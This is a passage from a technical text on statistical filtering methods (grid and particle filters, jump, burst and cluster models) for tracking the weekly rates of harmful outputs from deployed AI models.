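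Engineers usually respond by moving the grid. Duník and colleagues centre it on the current estimate and extend it five or six standard deviations to each side. In the lecture slides *Point-Mass Method* (2007), Šimandl asks for at least three. Kitagawa shifts the grid at every step to keep the most probable value near the centre, so a small grid can follow a quantity that drifts a long way.

These rules are risky for incident monitoring. For the self-harm category, six standard deviations on each side of 4 per 100,000 give a range of 0.35 to 45. Suppose a new jailbreak pushes the rate to 100 per 100,000. If the grid is fixed, the probability concentrates at the highest point, and the estimate cannot exceed 45, however many incidents follow. A moving grid would catch up, but its estimates would be too low until it did.

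A filter for a single failure rate can use a fixed grid instead of a moving one. The rate cannot exceed one, and 692 points can span six powers of ten, so the grid can cover almost every rate that a developer could measure. This answers Künsch's objection for one rate, but not for several rates at once.

The lower end is harder to choose because the rate has no natural minimum. After the 26 weeks without an incident in the previous section, the posterior-mode filter's normal curve has about 2% of its probability below 0.01 per 100,000. A weekly sample of 50,000 outputs would almost always contain no incidents whether the rate was 0.01 or 0.001, so the counts cannot distinguish the two. The grid's lower end is therefore an assumption about how low the rate can go. It has little effect on the upper limit, but the lower limit and the average log rate depend on it. Extending the grid down to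 0.0001 per 100,000 adds about 230 points.

### How fine the spacing must be

The points must be close enough together to represent both the weekly drift and the likelihood.

Šimandl's empirical rule allows a spacing of up to two standard deviations of the drift. In the running example that is 0.4, twenty times the spacing chosen above. At that spacing, neighbouring grid points are so far apart that the transition matrix moves too little probability between them, and the drift variance on the grid is 0.034 instead of 0.04. At a spacing of 0.6, the variance is 0.008, a fifth of the intended value. The program then treats the drifting rate as almost constant and responds too slowly when it rises.

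Kitagawa's results also suggest that the rule is too lenient. He ran the grid filter on 500 simulated measurements with normal noise, for which the Kalman filter is exact, and measured how far the grid's distributions were from the Kalman filter's. The fitted drift had a standard deviation of about 0.11. With grid points 0.16 apart (1.4 standard deviations), the error was 0.20. Halving the spacing reduced the error to 0.015, and halving it again reduced the error to 0.002. A spacing of no more than one drift standard deviation is a safer starting point.

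When counts are high, the likelihood limits the grid spacing more tightly than the drift does. On the log scale, the likelihood's width is about 1/√y for a count of y, which is 0.09 for the most common failure. The correct standard deviation of the log rate after a typical week is about 0.08. With a spacing of 0.2, which is fine enough for the drift, the reported standard deviation would range from 0.06, when the estimate falls on a grid point, to 0.10, when it falls midway between two points. The reported uncertainty would change from week to week only because of the grid's position.

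With grid points 0.02 apart, the likelihood becomes narrower than the gap between points only above 2,500 incidents a week. That is a failure rate of 5%, and a developer has little need for a filter when failures are that common.

### Testing the grid

The standard check is to halve the spacing, run the filter again on the same counts and compare the results. For example, in the update with six incidents, a very coarse grid with a spacing of 0.8 and one point at λ = 2 gives an estimated mean of 3.46. Moving all the points by half a step changes the estimate to 3.13, so it depends on where the points lie. A spacing of 0.4 gives 3.28, and further halving doesn't change the second decimal.

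Passing this test for one update is not enough. A spacing of 0.4 gives the right mean here but makes the drift variance 14% too small, so over many weeks the variance before each new count would settle about 8% too low. The developer should therefore repeat the test on a long series of counts, including some high ones and some long runs of zeros.

The comparison should also use the quantity the developer intends to report. On a grid of 100 points, Kitagawa's maximum log-likelihood was within 0.005 of its final value, but the drift variance he estimated from it was 17% too low. He needed 400 points to reduce that error to about 1%.

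Halving the spacing does not reveal a range that is too narrow, because the results can stabilize while still being wrong. Kitagawa repeated his experiment with a range of −4 to 4 instead of −8 to 8. With few points, the narrow range was more accurate because its points lay closer together. But from 800 points on, its error stayed between 0.002 and 0.003, while the error of the wider range fell to 0.0001.

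To test the range, the developer has to widen it and compare the results again. For a quicker weekly check, the developer can look at the probability in the lowest and highest few grid points. If the highest points hold more than a negligible share, the true rate may lie above the grid.

### Several failure rates at once

A grid for two failure rates needs a point for every pair of values, or 692² (about 479,000) points. A full transition matrix between those points would have about 230 billion entries. If the two rates drift independently, the program can instead spread the probability along one axis and then the other. This takes about 660 million multiplications, which is still practical for a weekly calculation.

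The number of points is harder to reduce. Tracking d rates requires Nᵈ points, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Three rates require 331 million points, which take up nearly three gigabytes of memory, and the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked would require about 10⁵⁷ points.

Kitagawa did run a four-dimensional grid, for the position and velocity of an object tracked by radar. It had 6.25 million points and took 259 seconds to process 100 observations, which would be fast enough for weekly data. But with four failure rates, a grid that size has only 50 values for each rate. Spread over six powers of ten, those values would be 0.28 apart on the natural log scale, which is coarser than the weekly drift. To space them finely enough, the developer would have to give up most of the range, which is there to protect against surprises.

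Matoušek and colleagues compress the probability table into a chain of much smaller tables, called a tensor train. The storage needed grows in proportion to the number of dimensions if the size of the links between the tables stays fixed. The method works better when the hidden quantities are related in simpler ways.

The developer can often avoid the problem by running a separate grid for each category. This gives the exact joint answer if the starting distributions are independent, the rates drift independently, and each count depends only on its own rate. Twenty grids store about 14,000 probabilities and need about ten million multiplications a week.

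Real failure rates may well move together, since a new model or system prompt can affect many categories at once. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rates for harassment, hate and extremism all rose, although the rate for sexual content fell. Separate grids still give valid answers as long as each has the right drift rule for its category. But each grid uses only its own category's counts, so a sharp rise in harassment does not raise the estimate for hate.

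The loss is greatest for the rarest failures, whose own counts contain the least information. Separate grids also cannot give the probability that two linked rates are both above their limits, because multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if the rates are independent.

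## The particle filter

When a developer tracks several failure rates jointly, a grid needs too many points to be practical, even though a few weeks of data rule out nearly all of them. A particle filter replaces the fixed points with a random sample of possible states, called particles, which become concentrated around the values that the counts support. The developer can choose the number of particles, but the result contains random error.

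*Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation* (Gordon, Salmond and Smith, 1993) introduced the simplest particle filter, the bootstrap filter. Researchers had used random samples for filtering as early as 1969, but Künsch points out that these earlier methods lacked the resampling step, without which the number of particles needed for a given accuracy grows very rapidly over time.

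### The algorithm

For one failure rate, the filter might hold N = 5,000 particles, each with its own log rate and a weight. The weights sum to one. Each week has four steps:

1. Draw: add a separate normal random number with standard deviation 0.2 to each particle's log rate, which represents one week of drift.
2. Weight: multiply each particle's weight by the Poisson probability of the week's count at that particle's rate, then divide all the weights by their total.
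3. Measure the effective sample size, ESS = 1 / Σ wᵢ². It is 5,000 when all particles have equal weight and one when a single particle has all of it.
4. Resample if the effective sample size has fallen below a chosen share of N, usually a half or a third. Pick N particles with replacement, with probabilities equal to their weights, and reset every weight to 1/N.

Resampling removes particles with implausible rates and copies those with plausible ones, and the next week's drift separates the copies. Gordon, Salmond and Smith resampled after every measurement. Waiting until the weights are uneven is better, because resampling adds noise at first and improves the estimates only later. A balanced scheme reduces that noise with almost no extra computation. It lays the weights end to end along a line, places N equally spaced marks on the line from one random starting position, and copies each particle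 once for every mark that falls within its weight. A particle with weight w therefore always gets within one of Nw copies.

Before resampling, the developer calculates the results as with a grid, using the particles' weights in place of the grid probabilities. For example, after a week with six self-harm incidents, the grid filter gave a 22% probability that λ exceeds 4. With 5,000 particles, 95% of runs would give a figure between about 19.5% and 24.5%. Halving the width of this range takes four times as many particles.

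### Why zeros are harmless and bursts are not

After a week with no incidents, a particle with expected count λ gets a weight proportional to e^(−λ). For the rarest failure in the running example, this factor is 0.90 at λ = 0.1 and 0.82 at λ = 0.2. Doubling the rate therefore lowers a particle's weight by only about a tenth, so nearly all particles remain useful.

The table gives the effective sample size after one update of 5,000 equally weighted particles. The log rate starts from its settled variance, which is 0.163 for self-harm content and 0.65 for the rarest failure.

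| Failure | Expected count (prior median) | Incidents in the week | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest | 0.1 | 0 | 4,940 |
| Rarest | 0.1 | 1 | 3,470 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 0 | 3,420 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 2 | 4,830 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 6 | 1,900 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 20 | about 3 |

A particle filter handles low counts well, but a burst of incidents causes problems. As Gordon and colleagues explained in their original paper, if the likelihood is high only where the prior is low, few particles lie in the region that matters. The filter then discards the rest and copies those few many times.

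Before the burst, the log rates of the self-harm particles have a standard deviation of 0.40. If the model allows no jumps, 20 incidents raise the exact answer from an expected count of 2 to about 10, an increase of 1.6 on the log scale, or 4 prior standard deviations. The highest of 5,000 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to an expected count of 8.9. In a typical run, therefore, no particle reaches the centre of the correct distribution.

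That furthest particle takes about half of the total weight, and the estimate is near 8 instead of 10. The filter is also overconfident, since the reported standard deviation of the log rate is about 0.14 when it should be 0.25. The furthest particle's position varies by chance, falling below 7.6 in one run out of ten and above 10.4 in another one out of ten.

Resampling then makes half of the next week's particles copies of a single particle. If that week also has 20 incidents, the estimate rises to only about 12, but the exact answer is about 16. Künsch warns that a filter can lose track completely after one such week, even though later drift makes the particles diverse again.

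### How many particles a burst needs

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) showed that importance sampling needs roughly exp(D) draws, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the posterior lies from the distribution the draws came from. For the week with 20 incidents, D is about 8.0 and exp(D) is about 3,000. A filter with 5,000 particles is therefore barely past the threshold, and accuracy improves slowly beyond it. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which applies the result to rare events, derives an error bound that shrinks with only the fourth root of the number of draws, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many particles.

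*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes how the effective sample size (ESS) depends on a different measure, the chi-square divergence. With many particles, N/ESS approaches one plus this divergence, which is about 19,000 here, so an ESS of 100 would take about 1.9 million particles. This measure is stricter because it squares the weights, which lets a few very large ones dominate. The figure of about 3 in the table is too high because the formula uses only the existing particles and can't account for a region that none of them reached.

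Using 1.9 million particles is practical for one failure rate, since an ordinary computer could do the weekly update in perhaps a second. But under the statistical model, the chance of 20 incidents in a week is only about one in 2.5 million, so a developer who sees such a week should suspect that the model is wrong before suspecting that there are too few particles.

### Proposals that use the new count

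The bootstrap filter moves its particles before it looks at the week's count. In *Filtering via Simulation* (1999), Michael Pitt and Neil Shephard called such moves "blind" and the filter "not robust to outliers". Their remedy, the auxiliary particle filter, uses the count twice:

1. For each of last week's particles, compute the probability of the new count at its most likely new rate. With a random walk that is simply its old rate.
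2. Pick particles in proportion to these probabilities and move each one by a random week of drift.
3. Weight each moved particle by the likelihood at its new rate divided by the likelihood at its old one.

The last step corrects for the selection, so the filter still approximates the same distribution. After 20 incidents, a particle at λ = 4 is about 140,000 times as likely to be picked as one at λ = 2, so the filter rarely picks particles that fit the data much worse than others.

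A further refinement steers the random move as well. *Auxiliary variable based particle filters* (1999) describes it for likelihoods whose logarithm curves downward everywhere, as the Poisson likelihood's does on the log-rate scale. Expanding that logarithm to second order around each particle's expected position gives a normal distribution from which to draw the particle's new rate. The extended Poisson-Kalman filter uses the same expansion for its final estimate, which overshoots after a high count. In a particle filter, the expansion only determines where the particles go, and the weights correct its error.

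Pitt and Shephard tested the basic auxiliary method on a simulated ship tracked by compass bearings, with 4,000 or 8,000 particles. The method was typically more accurate than the bootstrap filter, but the margin narrowed as the number of draws grew.

For the burst of self-harm incidents, even a perfect proposal would help only moderately. If the filter picked last week's particles by the exact probability of the new count and then moved each one in the best possible way, it would still need about 340,000 particles, instead of 1.9 million, for an effective sample size of 100. A rise from 2 to 10 within one week would be a move of eight drift standard deviations, so under the model, last week's expected count was more likely already near 7. The filter would still need so many particles because almost none of last week's are near that value.

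Pitt and Shephard acknowledged this second weakness, the poor representation of the tails, but the auxiliary filter does not address it. Künsch notes that looking at the new count may not help substantially, and suggests also going back several steps to redraw earlier states. *A forward-only scheme for online learning of proposal distributions in particle filters* (2026) describes a filter that learns its proposals as data arrive and compares it with the bootstrap filter.

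### Wider transitions

A developer can also let the particles spread further each week. If the drift standard deviation rises from 0.2 to 0.5 for the week of the burst, the particles reach well past the exact answer and the effective sample size rises from about 3 to about 9. But this changes the model, so the exact answer moves from 10 to nearly 15. A filter that used the wider drift every week would also follow ordinary noise too closely. Letting only a small share of particles make large jumps avoids that problem, because most particles still drift slowly.

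Widening only the proposal is safer. The filter draws particles from the wider distribution and multiplies each particle's weight by the ratio of the true drift density to the wider density, which leaves the exact answer unchanged.

Gordon and colleagues suggested two other repairs. "Roughening" adds a small random jitter to resampled particles, proportional to the range of the particles divided by their number. For a single rate and 5,000 particles, their recommended setting gives a jitter of about 0.0001 on the log scale, which is negligible next to a weekly drift of 0.2. "Prior editing" checks particles against the next measurement and replaces those that are far from it. In their tracking example, the filter held 4,000 particles but rejected about 100,000 candidates at the most informative measurements.

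### Tests against a known answer

*Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (Ross, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on particle filters for monitoring. Its alarm depends on the probability that a drifting quantity is still within an acceptable range.

Ross first used normally distributed data, for which the Kalman filter gives the exact probability under the assumed model. The true value starts at 0, climbs to 0.9, stays there for a while and returns to 0. The acceptable range is −0.5 to 0.5. The errors below come from 200 simulated series of 200 observations each.

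| Particles | Root mean squared error of the probability | 95% of errors are below | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0102 | 0.022 | 0.22 |
| 2,000 | 0.0049 | 0.011 | 0.12 |
| 5,000 | 0.0032 | 0.007 | 0.07 |

Ten times as many particles reduced the typical error by a factor of 3.2, the square root of ten, as theory predicts for random sampling. Sampling error is greatest when the probability is near one half, so an alarm set at 0.5 depends on the filter's least precise estimates. The largest errors therefore matter more than the averages. Still, the filter detected both the departure from the acceptable range and the return in every run, and with 5,000 particles the average delay was about 1.5 observations in each case.

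Ross's second test is closer to incident monitoring. An inspector checks batches of 500 items. The true defect rate is 1% for 50 batches, climbs to 4% by batch 110, stays there until batch 150 and falls back to 1% by batch 200. A rate above 2% is unacceptable, so batch 71 is the first bad one and batch 184 is the first good one afterwards. The filter uses a binomial likelihood and a random walk for the logit of the rate, with a standard deviation of 0.08 per batch. Ross chose each alarm threshold by simulation, aiming for one false alarm in 200 batches at a steady, acceptable rate.

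| | 1,000 particles | 5,000 particles |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm when the probability of an acceptable rate falls below | 0.990 | 0.985 |
| Average detection delay, in batches | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Missed detections | none | none |
| Average recovery delay, in batches | 12.7 | 12.1 |
| Missed recoveries | 8.2% | 4.8% |
| Average number of signals before batch 71 | 1.66 | 1.59 |

The near-zero detection delay is largely due to the threshold. At 0.985, the alarm sounds as soon as the filter's estimated probability that the rate is unacceptable reaches 1.5%, and the rate had been climbing for 20 batches before it crossed the limit. This sensitivity also causes the early signals. With 5,000 particles and a threshold of 0.5, the detection delay rose to 2.9 batches and early signals fell to 0.26 per run. With a threshold of 0.1, the delay was 9.0 batches and there were 0.006 early signals per run. The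 lower share of missed recoveries with 5,000 particles may also be partly due to the threshold, since an alarm at 0.985 switches off sooner than one at 0.990.

A batch of 500 has an expected count of five defects at a 1% defect rate and 20 at 4%. These counts are too high to represent the rare regime, since the two rarer failures in the running example have expected counts of 2 and 0.1. The defect rate also changes gradually, so the test contains no bursts. The effective sample size averaged 67% of the particles, as expected when no count is far from its prediction. Ross's results support particle filters for slow drift at moderate counts, but they don't show how well the filters handle rarer failures or bursts.

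### Unknown parameters and other count distributions

So far we have assumed that the drift variance is known. If we instead try to learn it by giving each particle its own fixed value, every particle will have the same value after enough weeks. Resampling favors particles with good values, but it can only eliminate values, not create new ones.

*Count time series prediction using particle filters* (Triantafyllopoulos, Shakandli and Campbell, 2019) compares two ways to estimate parameters with a particle filter. The Liu–West filter moves each particle's parameter value slightly towards the average across all particles, then adds a little noise, in amounts that keep the mean and variance the same. The Storvik filter stores summary statistics of each particle's path and uses them to draw a new parameter value at each step.

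The researchers simulated 100 series of 100 Poisson counts, in which the log rate moved around a fixed average, and ran both filters with 1,000 particles. The true variance of the random changes in the log rate was 1.35. The Liu–West filter's estimates averaged 1.23 and the Storvik filter's averaged 4.12, and the Storvik filter's forecast errors were twice as large as the Liu–West filter's. The changes had a standard deviation of 1.16 per step, compared with 0.2 in the running example, so the counts contained much more information about them than incident counts would. In another simulation with 70 counts, the Liu–West filter underestimated the variance, and a slower method that processes the whole series at once came closer.

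The same paper replaced the Poisson likelihood with two alternatives that allow overdispersion: a negative binomial distribution and a mixture of two Poisson distributions. In a particle filter, this changes only the weighting step. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues then forecast weekly medical contacts for schoolchildren with asthma in England from 1999 to 2005:

| Model and filter | Root mean squared forecast error |
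|---|---|
| Poisson, Liu–West | 2.4 |
| Poisson, Storvik | 6.4 |
| Mixture of two Poissons, Liu–West | 26.9 |
| Negative binomial, gamma prior on the dispersion parameter | 18.7 |
| Negative binomial, uniform prior from 0 to 50 | 2,105 |

Changing the prior for a single parameter made the error over 100 times as large. The mean absolute error in the worst row was only 137, so a few very large misses must account for most of that error. The fitted dispersion parameter was low, which is evidence of strong overdispersion and against the Poisson model, even though that model forecast best. The Poisson model may have absorbed the extra scatter by letting its log rate move a lot from week to week. A developer who adds an overdispersion parameter should compare forecasts under several priors before relying on any of them.

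### When particles are worth their noise

For a single failure rate with known drift, a grid is simpler than a particle filter, gives the same answer every time and handles bursts without losing accuracy. A grid also works with one unknown parameter. If that is the drift variance, the developer can run 20 grids, each with a different value for it, and weight each grid by how well it predicted the counts.

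Particle filters become attractive when several categories move together, as long as there aren't too many. Gordon and colleagues used 4,000 particles to track a ship's position and velocity in two dimensions, and noted that a grid of 4,000 points would have only about eight values for each of the four quantities. Ross later used 5,000 particles for 11 linked measurements of wine. The average effective sample size was 1,598, although the filter had to resample at 85% of steps.

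Twenty independently drifting rates are harder to track jointly. If each category has an expected count of two, a joint filter with 5,000 particles would have an effective sample size of roughly 40 in a typical week. With an expected count of 125 in each, one particle would hold practically all the weight. The log-weights of independent categories add up, so their variance grows with the number of categories. According to *Generative Model Proposal based Particle Filtering for Data Assimilation* (2026), one particle ends up with nearly all the weight unless log N, where N is the number of particles, is at least about half that variance. The number of particles must therefore grow exponentially with the number of independent categories. It is better to track such categories with separate filters, as with grids, and use a joint particle filter for categories that share a few common causes.

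The other good reason to use a particle filter is a complicated incident process. The bootstrap filter only has to simulate how the state changes and needs no formula for the probability of that change. Steyn, Parag and colleagues (2025), in *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models*, use this to handle reporting delays and under-reporting of COVID-19 cases in one model. A developer could do the same if users report failures days after they occur. To estimate unknown parameters, Steyn and colleagues run the whole filter repeatedly with different values and keep those that fit the data well. This takes much more computation than the Liu–West filter, but there is plenty of time for it when data arrive weekly.

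A flexible model can still be slow to adjust to a change. In *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance*, Manathunga, Osgood and colleagues (2026) used a particle filter to choose how many blood samples to test each week so that the interval for an infection rate would be narrow enough. When the simulated transmission rate changed without warning, only 89% of intervals were narrow enough until the filter adjusted to the new rate, although the method had predicted 96%.

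Programming errors in a particle filter are easy to mistake for random noise, so the code needs a test with a known answer. Steyn and colleagues recommend running the filter on a simple model that a grid method can also solve and comparing the results. For incident monitoring, that model is a single failure rate with a Poisson count, and the test data should include a week with a burst of incidents.

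## Clustered incidents, sudden jumps and heavy-tailed severity

A week with 20 self-harm incidents is so improbable under the running example's model that the developer should look for a cause the model leaves out. A single user may have produced all 20 incidents, or the failure rate may have jumped overnight. If the developer tracks total harm instead of the number of incidents, one severe incident can also outweigh a year of minor ones. Writers call all three heavy-tailed, but each needs a different fix. Clusters need a larger measurement variance, jumps need a new law of motion, and extreme severity needs a different quantity to track.

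### How clusters inflate the variance

Suppose that clusters of incidents, each from one user, arrive at random with a mean of μ a week, and that a cluster contains S incidents. If N clusters arrive, the count y has mean N·E[S] and variance N·Var(S). Averaging over N, whose mean and variance are both μ, gives

Var(y) = μ Var(S) + μ E[S]² = μ E[S²].

The mean count is μE[S], so the variance is larger than the mean by the factor

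F = E[S²] / E[S].

F is also the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen incident belongs to, so a few large clusters can raise it a lot. If 90% of clusters of self-harm incidents contain one incident and 10% contain six, the average cluster size is 1.5 but F is 3. With two incidents expected a week, the variance of the weekly count is 6 instead of 2. Setting R to F times the forecast count allows for this in a Kalman filter and lowers the filter's settled gain from 0.25 to 0.15.

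Knowing which users produced the incidents matters even more. Suppose the developer is testing whether clusters have doubled in frequency, from 1.33 to 2.67 a week. Six incidents from six users are 17 times as probable under the doubled rate as under the old one. Six incidents from one user are only half as probable, because they form a single cluster, which is slightly below the old average. A Poisson filter that uses only the total gives odds of about 9 to 1 for a doubled rate in both cases.

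Random sampling removes most small clusters. If the developer labels a random fraction f of all turns, the factor becomes 1 + f(F − 1). For a sample of 50,000 turns from 50 million a week, f is 0.001, and an F of 3 shrinks to 1.002. Six incidents from one user in such a sample would suggest thousands from that user in the full traffic. Clustering matters much more if the developer monitors all traffic or labels every turn of each sampled conversation. Williams and colleagues labelled only the last reply in each conversation, so one long conversation could not contribute several incidents.

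### Negative binomial likelihoods

If the data don't identify users, the filter can still use a likelihood with a larger variance, such as the negative binomial distribution that the discounted gamma filter uses to forecast the next count. The week's rate then varies around λ according to a gamma distribution with shape r. The earlier formula applies with a⁻ = r and b⁻ = r/λ, so the count has mean λ and variance λ + λ²/r. As Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues note, the distribution approaches the Poisson when r is large.

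For self-harm content, r = 1 gives the variance of 6 from the cluster example. After a week with six incidents, using r = 1 shifts the grid filter's 95% interval for λ from 1.6–5.8 to 1.2–4.9 and lowers the chance that λ exceeds 4 from 22% to 8%.

The same distribution describes events that affect many users for a single week, such as a news story that prompts similar questions. Sampling does not dilute this effect, because the event raises the rate for the whole week. With r = 10, the rate varies by about 32% from week to week. This adds only 0.4 to the self-harm variance of 2, but it adds 1,563 to the variance of 125 for the most common failure. The gain for that failure falls from 0.85 to 0.45. Shared causes therefore matter most where counts are high and counting noise is relatively small. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (Berry and West, 2018) handles such excess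 variation by adding a separate random effect for each period to a Poisson model.

Choosing r is difficult. King and Kowal note that there is often little guidance on how to set it, and the asthma forecasts showed how much can depend on its prior. A developer with user identifiers can avoid choosing r by counting clusters.

### Counting clusters instead of incidents

Supermarkets have the same problem, because one customer may buy a single jar and another a whole case. *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series* (Berry, Helman and West, 2018) forecasts the number of transactions first and then the number of items in each. The number of transactions is easier to forecast than total sales, because part of the excess variance in sales comes from differences in transaction size. A developer can likewise run any of the count filters on the number of users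 with at least one incident, and track incidents per user separately.

Berry and colleagues model the sizes with a chain of conditional probabilities. Let π₁ be the probability that a user with one incident has a second, π₂ the probability that a user with two has a third, and so on. The probability that a user with at least one incident has more than k + 1 is then π₁π₂…πₖ₊₁. The developer can estimate each conditional probability from the data even when the product is tiny. For sizes beyond the end of the chain, where data run out, the supermarket model either leaves the size unspecified or draws it from past extreme values.

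Deciding what counts as a cluster takes judgment. Grouping incidents by user keeps one persistent user from dominating the count. Grouping them by attack is riskier, because a jailbreak that spreads from one user to 500 would still count as one cluster, and the filter would not detect the growth that the developer most needs to see.

### Incidents that trigger other incidents

A jailbreak spreads when users copy it from each other. A Hawkes process models this by letting each incident raise the rate of later ones:

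λ(t) = μ + Σ g(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the base rate, the sum runs over past incidents, and g describes how the effect of an incident fades over time. The area under g is the branching ratio η, the average number of further incidents that one incident triggers directly. According to *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* (2020), η is also the share of all incidents that earlier ones triggered. Every chain of incidents eventually dies out if η is below one, but incidents may multiply without limit if it is above one. For a spreading exploit, η can therefore matter more than the current failure rate.

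Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, show that over long windows the variance of the count is the mean divided by (1 − η)². If half of all incidents are triggered by others, the variance is four times the mean. Solving for η gives a quick estimate that needs no assumption about g:

η ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance)

Drift in the rate raises this estimate even without triggering. Suppose the most common failure has no triggering, but its rate varies by 20% from week to week around 125. The variance of the weekly count is then about 763, and the formula gives η = 0.60. Hardiman and Bouchaud found that their estimate for price changes in stock futures approached one as they lengthened the window, and they note that slow variation in the rate registers as self-excitation under this method.

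The estimate is also fragile when incidents are rare. In a year with five incidents, it is −0.04 if they all fall in different weeks and 0.13 if two fall in the same week.

For weekly data, a filter can use a discrete version of the model, in which the expected count is μₜ + ηyₜ₋₁. The filter estimates the base rate μₜ and treats last week's count, yₜ₋₁, as known. *An estimation procedure for the Hawkes process* (2015) uses a similar approximation, an autoregressive model for whole numbers. With μ = 1.2 and η = 0.4, the long-run average is two incidents a week. After a week with six incidents, the expected counts for the next three weeks are 3.6, 2.6 and 2.3, so four incidents in the first of those weeks would not suggest that the base rate had risen. Because last week's count adds to the rate and not to its logarithm, the mean forecast remains finite as long as η is below one, a property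 that the burglary model examined by Papamichalis and colleagues lacked.

Hawkes models work better with a complete record of flagged conversations than with a small sample. If the developer samples one turn in a thousand, last week's count is a poor guide to how many incidents in the full traffic could have triggered others.

### Why the Kalman filter lags after a jump

A cluster raises the count briefly, whereas a new model or system prompt can change the incident rate itself. The Kalman filter handles such jumps poorly because it adjusts its estimate by the same fraction of the gap between the count and the forecast, whether the count is one or 20 above the forecast.

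Suppose the expected number of self-harm incidents per week jumps from 2 to 10, and exactly 10 occur in each following week. With its settled gain, the Kalman filter estimates 4.0, 5.4 and 6.6 in the first three weeks and takes more than eight weeks to cover 90% of the jump. With the rarest failure's gain of 0.06, it would take 37 weeks. The posterior-mode filter for the log rate is faster, with estimates of 4.7, 7.0 and 8.4, but it also assumes gradual drift. Santitissadeekorn and colleagues say that their related filter moves toward the new value at some "learning rate" after a step change, and that it does not aim to detect when the change happened.

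The remedy is a law of motion that allows large steps but makes them rare. With jump probability ε and jump variance J, the new log rate has the density

p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) = (1 − ε) N(xₜ; xₜ₋₁, q) + ε N(xₜ; xₜ₋₁, q + J),

where N(x; m, v) is the normal density with mean m and variance v. In a grid filter, the developer only has to recompute the transition matrix. Let ε be 1%, or one jump every two years, and let jumps have a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log scale, which is a factor of 4.5.

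After a week with six self-harm incidents, the probability of a jump rises from 1% to only 1.3%, so the filter still treats the week as mostly noise. After a week with 20 incidents, the probability is 99%, and the estimate moves immediately to about 19. The exact estimate was about 10 when the model allowed only gradual drift.

A Student-t distribution for the weekly step has a similar effect without a separate jump probability. Its centre resembles a normal curve, but its tails shrink much more slowly. With three degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.2, the rate has a 0.2% chance of rising at least fivefold in a week, compared with 0.14% for the mixture above. Under normally distributed drift, such a rise would be a step of eight standard deviations and have a probability below one in a million billion. The mixture's advantage is that it gives the probability of a jump, which a developer can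 check against known events.

### Telling a jump from a burst

A filter that allows only for jumps will classify every extreme week as a jump, so the model also needs to include bursts, which raise the rate for one week and then vanish. Fisch, Eckley and Fearnhead (2020) point out in *Innovative And Additive Outlier Robust Kalman Filtering With A Robust Particle Filter* that outliers in the measurement and in the state look much the same at first, but later observations distinguish them.

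Suppose that each week has a 1% chance of a lasting jump and a 1% chance of a burst, both with the same distribution of sizes. After a week with 20 self-harm incidents, the two explanations are almost equally likely. The underlying expected count is now about 19 if there was a jump and about 2.3 if there was a burst. The average of the whole distribution is 11, which is unlikely under either explanation.

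The next week usually settles the matter. The table shows what the filter concludes if nothing else unusual happens in that week.

| Incidents in the second week | Probability of a lasting jump | Most probable expected count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| 6 | 12% | 3.7 |
| 15 | 99% | 16.5 |

With six incidents, the question remains unanswered for another week. For the rarest failure, it could remain unanswered for months, because a week with no incidents is likely even after the rate has risen several-fold.

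Fisch and colleagues built a particle filter for this situation. Each particle stores a history of which observations were outliers and how large they were. Given that history, the remaining problem is linear with normal noise, so an ordinary Kalman filter solves it exactly. The particle filter uses the new observation to propose outliers, which prevents the loss of useful particles that a burst causes in the bootstrap filter. In a random-walk example with only 20 particles, the filter gave roughly equal weight to both explanations when a jump occurred and identified the right one after the next observation.

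In their simulations, this filter matched the ordinary Kalman filter when there were no outliers. It was more accurate than filters built for only one type of outlier, even on data that contained just that type. However, the scores excluded the outliers, and in some settings the comparison of squared errors also excluded one or two observations after each outlier. The scores therefore don't measure accuracy in the weeks when the type of outlier is still uncertain, which matter most to a safety team.

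A developer who has the outputs can examine them instead of waiting for more data. Twenty incidents suggest a burst if they all came from one account, or a change in the model if they came from unrelated users asking ordinary questions.

Abraham and colleagues inferred phases of risk for autonomous vehicles from press-reported incidents and compared them with phases from mandatory reports to California's vehicle regulator. Agreement was barely above chance, at 0.062 on a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect. Human judgment also helped, as experts who read the same data found changes that the statistics had missed. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues found one lasting rise, in March 2022, but had no mandatory reports to check it against.

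### Planning for release dates

Many jumps have known dates, since the developer decides when to release a model or change a system prompt. The filter should use a larger drift variance in those weeks. The median change between successive models, a factor of 1.5, corresponds to a variance of 0.36 on the log scale, nine times the usual weekly drift variance. The 0.36 estimate is probably somewhat too high, because the measured changes include counting noise and ordinary drift.

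Setting the drift variance to 0.36 in the release week raises the self-harm gain on the log scale from 0.25 to 0.49. The gain then falls to 0.36 and 0.31 over the next two weeks as data from the new model accumulate. The developer doesn't need a jump detector for this, and a random fluctuation three weeks later moves the estimate less than it would have in the release week.

A pre-release forecast can also shift the centre of the distribution. In the GPT-5.4 study, Williams and colleagues found that deployment simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, against 54% for a baseline built from challenging prompts. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, so the developer should widen the distribution as well as shift it.

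### Filters that discount outliers

Engineers often take the opposite approach and reduce the influence of surprising measurements. Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, prove that a single observation can have unlimited influence on the standard Kalman filter. Their method multiplies the logarithm of the likelihood by a weight W² between zero and one. For the Kalman filter, this is the same as dividing R by W². One of their choices is

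W² = 1 / (1 + (y − m⁻)² / (c²R)),

where c sets how large a surprise must be before the filter discounts it heavily. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) states the rule for a general likelihood, so a grid filter can apply it by raising the Poisson probability to the power W².

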